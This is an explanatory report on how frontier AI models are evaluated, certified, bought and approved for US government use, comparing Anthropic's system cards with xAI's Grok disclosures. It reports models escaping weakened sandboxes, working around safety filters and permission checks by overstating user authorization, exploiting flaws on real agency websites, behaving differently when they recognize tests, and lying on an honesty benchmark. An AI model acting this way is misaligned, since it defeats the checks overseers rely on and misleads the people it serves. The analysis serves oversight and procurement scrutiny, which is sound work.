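# Releasing frontier AI models to government customers: how safety evaluations are reported before deployment

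## How a frontier model reaches a government user

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies develop nearly all of them, including the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Governments now buy the same models the public uses, or versions adapted for official work, and their staff use them to draft and summarise text, write software and search large document collections. Few agencies have the specialist staff and close access to the model needed to repeat a developer's safety tests, so they rely heavily on what the developer reports.

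In the United States, which accounts for most of the public record, an official can use a trained model only after four decisions. The developer decides to release the model, a senior official authorizes the computer system that will host it, an agency buys access, and someone in that agency approves a particular use, such as summarizing case files. The order can vary, since an agency may sign a contract before the system is authorized.

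People use "safe" in two senses at each of these points. Sometimes they mean that intruders cannot get at the data on the system, and sometimes that the model behaves acceptably, for example by refusing to help build a weapon or by not inventing facts about an applicant. A system can be safe in one sense but not the other.

### The developer's decision to release

Before releasing a model, the developer runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. Testers might ask it how to grow a pathogen, have it try to break into a practice network, or try to persuade it to answer a request it has refused. Safeguards are the measures that limit harmful use: refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. An external evaluation is one done by a body other than the developer,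 such as a contractor, a non-profit, or a government institute like the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The developer then publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card, reporting the model's capabilities, the safety tests, the safeguards and the reasons for release.

Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that commits them in advance to particular protections for particular model capabilities. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections.

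In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk, and the company itself judges what counts as sufficient. A model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat reaches the "Critical" threshold, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

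The developer has more ways to refuse or limit a release than anyone else in the sequence. It can hold a model back, give it only to chosen customers, or release it with extra safeguards, and nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment. It also sees the most evidence, because it holds the full test results, while everyone later in the sequence relies on what it shares or on their own tests. But the policies cover a narrow range of behaviour. METR found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A few policies go further (Cohere's and NVIDIA's both list unlawful discrimination), but under most policies a model that slants a political answer or misreads a tax form would not cross any threshold, even though such failures may well be more likely in a government office.

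### The security authorization

Before a federal computer system goes into service, a senior official must authorize it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines this *security authorization to operate* as a management decision to "explicitly accept the risk" of running the system, given an agreed set of security and privacy controls. The official can refuse authorization or withdraw it later.

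For commercial cloud services, much of the evidence comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which certifies a service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. FedRAMP looks at incident reporting, vulnerability detection and annual independent assessments. Its *Key Security Indicators* (2026) add staff training and change logging, and *Identity and Access Management* (2026) covers account privileges and login methods. All of this bears on how well a service can prevent and detect intrusions.

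FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people, inside and outside government, took the program's "authorization" for a blanket acceptance of risk across all agencies, so the program now calls the result a "certification". Each agency must still complete its own authorization under FedRAMP's rules for agencies (FedRAMP, 2026). Those rules also bar an agency from requiring "additional information or materials" from a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The rule's title mentions only security requirements, so the rule may not cover requests for a developer's safety test results, but an official who wants those results would probably do better to ask for them in the contract.

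FedRAMP's process for fast-tracking AI assistants is far from a safety evaluation, because none of its criteria concern what the model writes in reply to a question. The process began in August 2025 and covers conversational AI services for federal workers. To qualify, a service needed single sign-on and similar business features, a guarantee of data separation, demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the federal council of chief information officers, a place on a government purchasing schedule, and the ability to meet FedRAMP's security requirements within two months (FedRAMP, 2025). ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the fast-track list.

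The Pentagon also has its own process for evaluating and authorizing cloud services, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) manages, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. DISA grades services by Impact Level (IL), which is based on the type of data and the harm that would result if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. In DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), IL2 is for unclassified data that needs no special control and IL4 is for controlled unclassified information. IL5 is for controlled information that needs more protection, including unclassified national security systems, and IL6 is for classified data up to secret. A typical control at IL4 through IL6 locks an administrator's account after three failed logins. An IL6 authorization is hard to obtain, but it includes no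 finding on whether the model's answers are true.

Safe model behavior and data security overlap in places. If text hidden in a document leads a model to send private files to a stranger, the model has misbehaved and data has leaked. Security reviewers have good reason to care about both, but they will find such a fault only if they test the model as well as the server around it.

### The purchase

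Contracting officers run the purchase with specialists in fields such as security, privacy, law and civil rights. For most civilian work, they follow a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which requires agencies to test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The buyers also see the vendor's proposal, any documents they requested and whatever the developer has published, which for a frontier model usually means the system card.

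Government buyers can reject a product or set contract terms, and the power to set terms matters more once an agency depends on the product. Vought requires contracts to let the agency keep testing after the award, on data that the vendor cannot see. He says only that agencies "should consider" requiring vendors to give notice before they add new features. Without that clause, an agency may later find that it is using a different product from the one it tested.

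### The approval of a use

An agency that has bought a lawful, authorized system still has to decide what its staff may do with it. In a companion memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) tells agencies to let trained officials accept the risk of a use at the lowest appropriate level. A footnote specifies that this process is separate from the authorization of the information system and does not replace it, so authorizing a system does not approve its uses.

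How much evidence the approving official sees depends on whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. A use can be high-impact even with a human reviewer. For high-impact uses, Vought requires the agency to test before deployment and write an impact assessment. A reviewer within the agency who was not involved in the development must then comment on the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. An agency that cannot inspect the model itself may query the service and study the answers, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. The agency must stop any high-impact use that does not meet these minimum practices.

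The minimum practices for high-impact AI have several exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance where it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Small, short pilots are exempt once the chief AI officer certifies them. Most ordinary office work, such as drafting a letter or tidying up minutes, isn't high-impact, so none of the practices apply to it.

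Neither memorandum applies to AI that forms part of a national security system, so the Pentagon's own policies apply instead on classified military networks. Those arrangements may change. On 27 October 2026, Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, ordered a study of how the department can adopt commercial AI on classified networks, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. The study will examine whether one security authorization could serve several military bodies, and its recommendations must also address how to manage AI models. It may run for 12 months.

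### Government versions

A system card describes a model as the developer tested it. The product an official uses also includes filters, standing instructions that the user never sees, and tools that let the model search files or send messages. A government version is a model or product adapted for official users, and any of these parts may differ from the public one. The developer may also have trained the model further, for example to refuse less often when an analyst asks about weapons. Each change may be sensible, but if testers measured a refusal rate with the public filters in place, a buyer can infer little from it about a version without them.

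In OMB's rules, Vought defines a "significant modification" as a change to an AI application or its context of use that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. For high-impact uses, the agency's impact assessment must provide for reassessment after such a change. But someone has to notice the change, and the agency may not know what the public version contained.

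Security requirements can alter the developer's safeguards. DISA requires military systems at every Impact Level to be able to encrypt stored data with keys that only the military customer controls, partly to keep the cloud company's staff out. A developer that normally looks for misuse by reviewing stored conversations could not review data encrypted this way without the customer's help, though filters that act on live text could still run. At IL6, where the cloud must stand alone or connect only to secret networks, the developer's monitoring team may see nothing unless the customer arranges it.

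### One finding, followed through

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests its model, Corvid, before release by having it summarize 500 long case files, each time hinting at the conclusion the reader expects. In 40 of the summaries, or 8%, Corvid leaves out evidence against that conclusion. No capability threshold covers this failure, so the release goes ahead. The developer adds a second model that checks each summary against the file, which reduces the failures to 5 in 500, or 1%. The system card gives the 1% figure and mentions "additional mitigations", but the 8% figure appears only in an internal report.

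A cloud company then sets up a government version. The checker runs on a separate server outside the system up for authorization, and the engineers leave it out to save months of paperwork. The authorizing official reviews a file that covers encryption, logins and incident reporting but doesn't mention summaries, finds everything in order, and signs.

The agency's buyers see the 1% figure in the public system card. They also run their own test on 60 short letters, and Corvid does well because the fault appears only with long files and a leading question. Their contract requires notice of new features, but the missing checker is not one, so they receive no notice.

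The agency first approves Corvid for drafting correspondence, which is not a high-impact use. Some months later, an office that hears disability appeals wants summaries of its files. The chief AI officer certifies a three-month pilot, for which the minimum practices apply only "where practicable". Caseworkers start typing requests such as "this applicant probably does not qualify, summarise the file". These requests closely resemble the prompt that produced the 8% figure, and the safeguard that lowered it is missing.

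No one in this case lied or clearly broke a rule. The developer knew about the fault but not about the appeals office, whose caseworkers did not know about the fault. The easiest time to bring these facts together would have been during the purchase, when the buyer could have asked the vendor which safeguards in the system card also ran in the government version.

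## What a system card contains and how it supports a release decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is a useful example of how a developer argues from test results to a release, because its main conclusions rest on quite different kinds of evidence. Anthropic published it on 22 September 2026, the day it announced the model. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and their results show how some of the same measurements have changed since.

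Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with earlier Fable and Mythos models throughout the system card. Each Fable and Mythos pair is the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks many requests about biology and hacking. Mythos blocks fewer, and only vetted people and organizations get direct access to it.

### The parts of a card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the Opus 5.5 card, is more than 200 pages long. It has a short introduction and seven main parts. The Opus 5.5 card begins with the same subjects as the first four parts, in the same order.

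| Part | Approximate pages | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, overall risk from misalignment |
| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, and the filters meant to prevent misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias, elections |
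| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of models that act through tools, and hidden instructions in files or web pages |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | Deception, honesty, evasion of oversight, and how far to trust the assessment itself |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent attitudes to its own situation |
| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science, office work and languages |

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's safety framework, and the section of the system card named after it contains most of the threshold decisions. The material on welfare and capabilities makes up about a third of the card and is less directly relevant to whether the release is safe.

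One card can report on several versions of a model. Anthropic tests the finished product, snapshots saved during training, and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Tests with safeguards show what an ordinary user would get, and removing the safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Anthropic labels each result in the Mythos 5.1 card with the configuration it tested. The labels are easy to skip, and a reader who does so may assume that a hacking score from one version and a refusal rate from another describe the same product.

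### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and makes a different argument for release for each threshold.

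For CB-1, Anthropic accepts that the model has the dangerous capability and relies on safeguards. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A developer using this reasoning can assume, without proof, that the model can help a novice, but it needs good evidence that the safeguards work.

For CB-2, Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 lacks the ability. In Anthropic's tests, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The conclusion about Opus 5.5 therefore relies on the conclusion about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty".

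Some of the tests behind the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 are automated, such as designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will still package their genetic cargo. In other tests, people work with the model on a long problem. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of one such trial from the newer card. Participants used Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of 16 in the bacteriophage group and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth group said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which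 technical details mattered.

These results are mixed. The estimated labour saved nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, but the low feasibility scores are what one would expect from a tool that cannot replace an expert. The participants' answers are also guesses about how they would have managed alone, which is weaker evidence than a comparison group would give. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2. thezvi agrees, but asks what higher score would have changed the decision, and the results he quotes don't include one. Unless Anthropic sets a score in advance, its staff must use their judgement to decide whether each model fits the CB-2 description.

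### The speed of AI research

Anthropic also has a threshold for models that automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The worry is that a developer whose models help build their successors could advance faster than anyone can check the results. Anthropic puts Opus 5.5 below this threshold because the model is far from substituting for the company's own scientists and engineers, and because internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. AI's effect on that pace is hard to isolate because staff numbers, computing power and research methods change at the same time.

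Anthropic adds that external testing produced findings consistent with its own. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release under an unpaid agreement, using five tasks and ten business days of access. One task was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another drew on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR's findings fit Anthropic's verdict but are not an audit of it. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold, and it did not assess the model's alignment. It drafted the summary in the card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

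By November it had become harder to argue that the threshold had not been reached. In the Mythos 5.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, Anthropic said it believed that internal use of the model did not double its overall rate of AI research progress. thezvi compares this with an estimated speed-up of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 repeated fits of the estimate, 32 came out at 2 or higher, so a doubling is less likely than not but still possible. Anthropic treated the threshold as not reached despite this doubt. thezvi argues that it should have treated the threshold as reached, much as it does with CB-1.

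The day after the release, thezvi reports, Anthropic disclosed that it had in fact met the threshold, in an update to its S-1, the document a US company files before offering shares to the public. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a certain acceleration, and the company based its finding on what it expected from future models. The card and the filing can both be true, since the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's direction. But an official who read only the passage about Mythos 5.2 would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had not met the threshold.

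Thresholds also change between cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. Two cards that both report "not reached" may therefore use different definitions, and a buyer comparing them should check which version of the policy applied to each.

### Misalignment

A misaligned model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to the August risk report for the reasoning.

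The Anthropic report bases the rating on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning skill at doing things unnoticed. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects all of its behaviour. Others concern how likely safeguards would be to prevent the harm if a model were misaligned. The claims use grades such as "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated", so the final rating depends on how Anthropic's staff weigh many pieces of evidence.

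A change of rating in 2026 shows how much depends on that weighing. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 referred to the alignment risk of Fable 5 as "very low". In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a worse rating of "low", even though it had done better than Mythos 5 on the company's main alignment test. Anthropic cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in separate hacking tests. Being less sure of its earlier conclusion seems a sensible reason to change the rating.

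The main test, the automated behavioral audit, puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 had the best result of any model so far, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment testing, but acknowledged that the testing still has limits.

Another test checks whether a model will break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% (roughly 60 scenarios), and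 Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The difference between the last two is too small to count as an improvement, but the drop from the earlier models is far larger than chance would produce. These percentages do not estimate how often a model would escape in an ordinary office, where most tasks do not require it.

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use the models. With Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own.

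### Safeguards

Opus 5.5 is good at hacking when its safeguards are off. In a test without them, it rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking evaluation in the system card, but saw no sign that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 but released Opus 5.5 to the public, so preventing misuse of Opus 5.5 depends heavily on its filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers.

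As evidence for those classifiers, Anthropic reports that they enforce the same policy as Opus 5's and are about as robust as Fable 5.1's. It also set a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The wider margin makes the classifiers block more legitimate work. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard and how long skilled people looked for one.

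Results on everyday harmful requests were mixed. Opus 5.5 handled single harmful requests slightly less well than Opus 5, mainly when they involved illegal substances. It handled longer conversations about biological weapons better, but those about influence operations and about tracking and surveillance worse. Anthropic described the two models' overall performance as broadly comparable and released Opus 5.5. A police or immigration agency might reasonably give the surveillance result more weight than Anthropic did.

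The card also covers agents, models that carry out tasks through software. Anthropic tested them without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Of the models it compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work and refused malicious requests least often. The two results probably share a cause, because a request to probe a network can look the same whether it comes from the network's owner or an intruder.

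In one case, Anthropic did not treat a threshold as reached even though a model scored within its range. On a test of how well a model could plan and run a covert influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models score too near the top for it to tell them apart) and the people the model tried to influence were simulated. These are good reasons to distrust the score, but they don't show that the model lacks the ability. Settling that would take a harder test, preferably one with human subjects. The helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5.1 and higher than Opus 5.

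### Who draws the conclusion

Anthropic runs most of the evaluations behind its release decisions. The Mythos 5.1 card says that input from external evaluators contributes to the company's risk determinations and launch decisions, but it does not describe their approval as a condition of launch. METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before release. UK AISI joined them for the 5.2 models.

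External testers can add to what readers learn from a system card. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and reported it in the card.

A developer may also hold back a model for reasons that system cards have no section on. According to *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a post on 30 November that the company was delaying a new model to strengthen its protections. The company had used its own models to search its internal infrastructure and found more than 18,000 security vulnerabilities, which it then fixed.

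The Opus 5.5 card came out on the day of release, so outsiders could not use it to object beforehand. It also records the evidence as of a single date. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company publishes risk reports every three to six months and separate incident reports between them. That report, dated 9 October, describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. An agency that reads only the card it received at purchase will miss later reports like this one.

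Google divides this material between model cards, which describe a Gemini model and summarize its content-safety results, and safety framework reports, which cover dangerous capabilities and thresholds. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* also describes separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities in the Gemini documentation. The shorter model card is easier to use when choosing an office assistant, but a contracting officer who asks Google only for "the model card" may receive little of the threshold reasoning that Anthropic puts near the front of its own.

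### What a clean test result proves

Many claims in a system card take the form "we tested for this and did not find it". The strength of such a claim depends on the number of tests, and a buyer can calculate it with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 independent harmful requests and it refuses all of them. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

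(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A model that passes all 300 tests could still fail on up to about 1% of similar requests, or about 10,000 in a million. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 tests cannot establish that. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass all 300 tests about 74% of the time.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. A bound of 0.01% requires about 30,000 clean tests, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million. The same calculation applies to a buyer's own trials. If an agency tried 60 letters, as in the hypothetical Corvid purchase, and found no errors, it would have ruled out only failure rates above roughly 5%.

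The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real requests. If the 300 prompts are ten ideas in 30 wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of an idea alike, the tester has only ten independent results and the upper bound rises to about 26%. Attackers are a harder problem because they look for the one wording that works and then repeat it, rather than sending typical requests. A low average failure rate is decent evidence of how the model handles ordinary requests from honest users, but much weaker evidence of how it handles a determined attacker.

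### Test conditions and evaluation awareness

Anthropic has made some of these criticisms of its own field. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, reports that the company wrote in a post of 13 November that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it". Results can shift when a tester changes a question from multiple choice to open-ended, or reorders the answers. Single-message tests miss people who escalate gradually, because a model may respond well to the first message and badly to the fifth. Refusal rates can also mislead, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well while failing someone in a crisis. Anthropic recommends that developers report statistical uncertainty, check automated graders against human experts and document test settings so that others can reproduce the results.

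Evaluators can also test a different version from the one released. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one, according to thezvi. Testing a stronger version gives some reassurance about a weaker one, at least for that ability. It gives less reassurance about behaviour, since further training can change how a model responds without changing its capabilities.

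Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model may have learned from its training data what tests look like, or it may notice clues, such as a company in the test that has no history and unusually tidy files. If it then behaves differently, the test result may be a poor guide to its behaviour outside tests. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since training could have rewarded caution in situations that resemble tests.

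If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the reported failure rate can be too low. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios. The model recognizes 600 of them as tests and behaves well in all 600, but it misbehaves in 20 of the other 400, or 5%. The tester reports a failure rate of 2%. In real use, if the model never mistakes a situation for a test, the rate would be 5%. Running more scenarios of the same kind would make the 2% figure more precise but no closer to 5%.

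A test can also overstate the risk. A model that assumes a scenario is an exercise might break out of a sandbox because it treats escape as the puzzle, but leave a real system alone.

Of the recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often voiced a suspicion that they were in a test, Help Net Security reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The two models had an escape rate of only 3.1% in the weakened sandbox. Some of the gap between their rate and Mythos 5.1's may come from better recognition of tests, but how much is unclear from the escape rates alone.

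Counting expressions of suspicion can also miss cases of evaluation awareness, because a model can recognize a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its "extended thinking", the working text a model produces before it answers. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In the August risk report, it lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes as one limitation of its misalignment argument.

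Anthropic responds by drawing on evidence from outside staged tests, including monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, and interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model. Transcripts of real work are probably the most useful to a buyer, since a model has less reason to mistake real work for a test. But Anthropic's engineers use Claude mainly to build software and AI systems, and a benefits office would use it for quite different work.

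### Whether the cards cover government versions

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no heading for a government version. In its introduction, Anthropic describes two configurations, one for general access and one for vetted users, and says the results come from their final snapshots unless otherwise noted. Anthropic's conclusions on weapons, hacking, AI research and misalignment in the Opus 5.5 card also include no separate finding for government customers.

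Some results would still apply to a government version. If it runs the same trained model, its knowledge of biology or software flaws should be much the same, so the capability tests remain a fair guide. Refusal rates apply less reliably. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its public chat service, the safety instructions in the system prompt (the product's standing instructions) improved how the model handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. A government version without those instructions might do worse.

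When Fable 5.2's filters block a request about hacking or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answers instead, according to Help Net Security. The safeguards also look for patterns of misuse across many requests, which for most customers involves keeping data for 30 days. An agency that hosts Fable on a closed network would need to arrange for both the older models and the monitoring.

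## Grok for Government: what xAI published about safety, and when

Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 system card on the day it announced the model. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to develop Grok. The company won a Pentagon contract and opened sales to every federal agency while its newest model, Grok 4, had no system card. It changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, after SpaceX acquired it, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

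### July 2025

In the week of 7 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized "for the horrific behavior many experienced" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

An earlier version of Grok had made those comments, but xAI soon found similar behaviour in Grok 4 and gave two causes. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about MechaHitler. When they asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what xAI or Musk had said, to match them. xAI changed the model's prompts, published the details and promised to keep monitoring. The changes may well have fixed the answers to those two questions, but it would take tests on many subjects to establish whether Grok would repeat something equally bad after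 a different search.

On 14 July, xAI launched xAI for Government, a line of products better known as Grok for Government. In *Announcing xAI for Government*, xAI (2025) reported a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and a place on the General Services Administration's purchasing schedule, which made Grok available to every federal agency. The company also offered custom models for national security, engineers with security clearances and, "soon", models for classified networks. The announcement contains no safety results and does not mention Grok's antisemitic comments from the week before.

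xAI was not the only winner. The Pentagon also chose Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to help develop AI workflows for national security missions, as Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported the next day.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI committed to being open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. When Fortune asked whether Grok 4 had a system card or would get one, the company did not answer, Nolan reports. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had skipped testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4 but gave no results, so nobody outside the company could check his claim when the Pentagon contract became public. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered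 which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their system cards were ready.

### The Grok 4 card

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, more than five weeks after the government launch. It has seven pages of text, compared with more than 200 in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1. xAI tested how easily people could abuse the model, whether it had tendencies such as lying or political bias, and how much it knew that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

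To test whether Grok would help with crimes, xAI wrote thousands of requests, translated them into several languages and had another model judge whether Grok refused. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks. The share of requests Grok answered was 0.00 without jailbreaks and at most 0.01 with them. These figures are rounded to two decimal places, so 0.00 could be anything below 0.5%, or as many as 14 of 3,000 requests.

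Grok 4 did less well when it had tools. On AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for agents, it complied with 14% even without a jailbreak. xAI also tested it on AgentDojo, in which attackers try to divert a model from its task, for example by getting it to send out private data. Only 2% of those attacks succeeded.

Grok 4's weakest result was on honesty. It lied on 43% of the 1,000 questions in MASK, which tests models in situations where lying would be useful. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer about the same fact in a neutral setting. On another test, a user's misleading hint reduced Grok 4's accuracy by 7%.

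To test for political bias, xAI asked Grok 4 paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. A second model scored the difference in tone between the two answers as 0 (no bias), 0.5 (some) or 1 (significant). The average was 0.36, so between 36% and 72% of the pairs showed at least some bias, depending on how many scored 1.

xAI removed the safeguards to test dangerous knowledge. On questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, the version on Grok's website scored 71% and the version for business customers 60%. Human experts score about 22%. xAI responded with filters for biological and chemical weapons across all its products. For hacking it relied on trained refusals and instructions, because outside testers, whom it did not name, had found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional at complete attacks. It did not test radiological or nuclear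 knowledge, reasoning that governments already restrict the relevant information and materials. Overall, it judged the model a low risk for both malicious use and loss of control.

Most of the protection against lying and bias came from instructions in the system prompt. xAI reports that these instructions sharply reduced both problems but publishes no scores without them, so an agency using different instructions could not tell how much worse Grok might behave. The published scores are for the products on sale in August, and they don't show how the July version would have scored. xAI also gives no test dates, so readers cannot tell from the card whether the evaluations Hendrycks mentioned took place before release.

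xAI did not discuss the July failure in the card. It named two faults of earlier Grok models, willingness to help with serious crime and susceptibility to hijacking, and left out the antisemitic comments. None of its tests measured hateful content. The bias test comes closest, but a model could answer every question about liberals and conservatives evenly and still praise Hitler. Nor did xAI report a test of the fault it had itself diagnosed in July, in which Grok found something objectionable in a search and adopted it.

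xAI's model card covers the website version and the version for business customers. It has no results for government versions, although xAI had been advertising custom models for officials since July.

### What later cards changed

xAI's cards have come out closer to release since then. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, states that the company evaluated the model before releasing it, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November. Grok 4.20 was slower. Developers could use it from 10 March 2026, according to AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is from 7 April.

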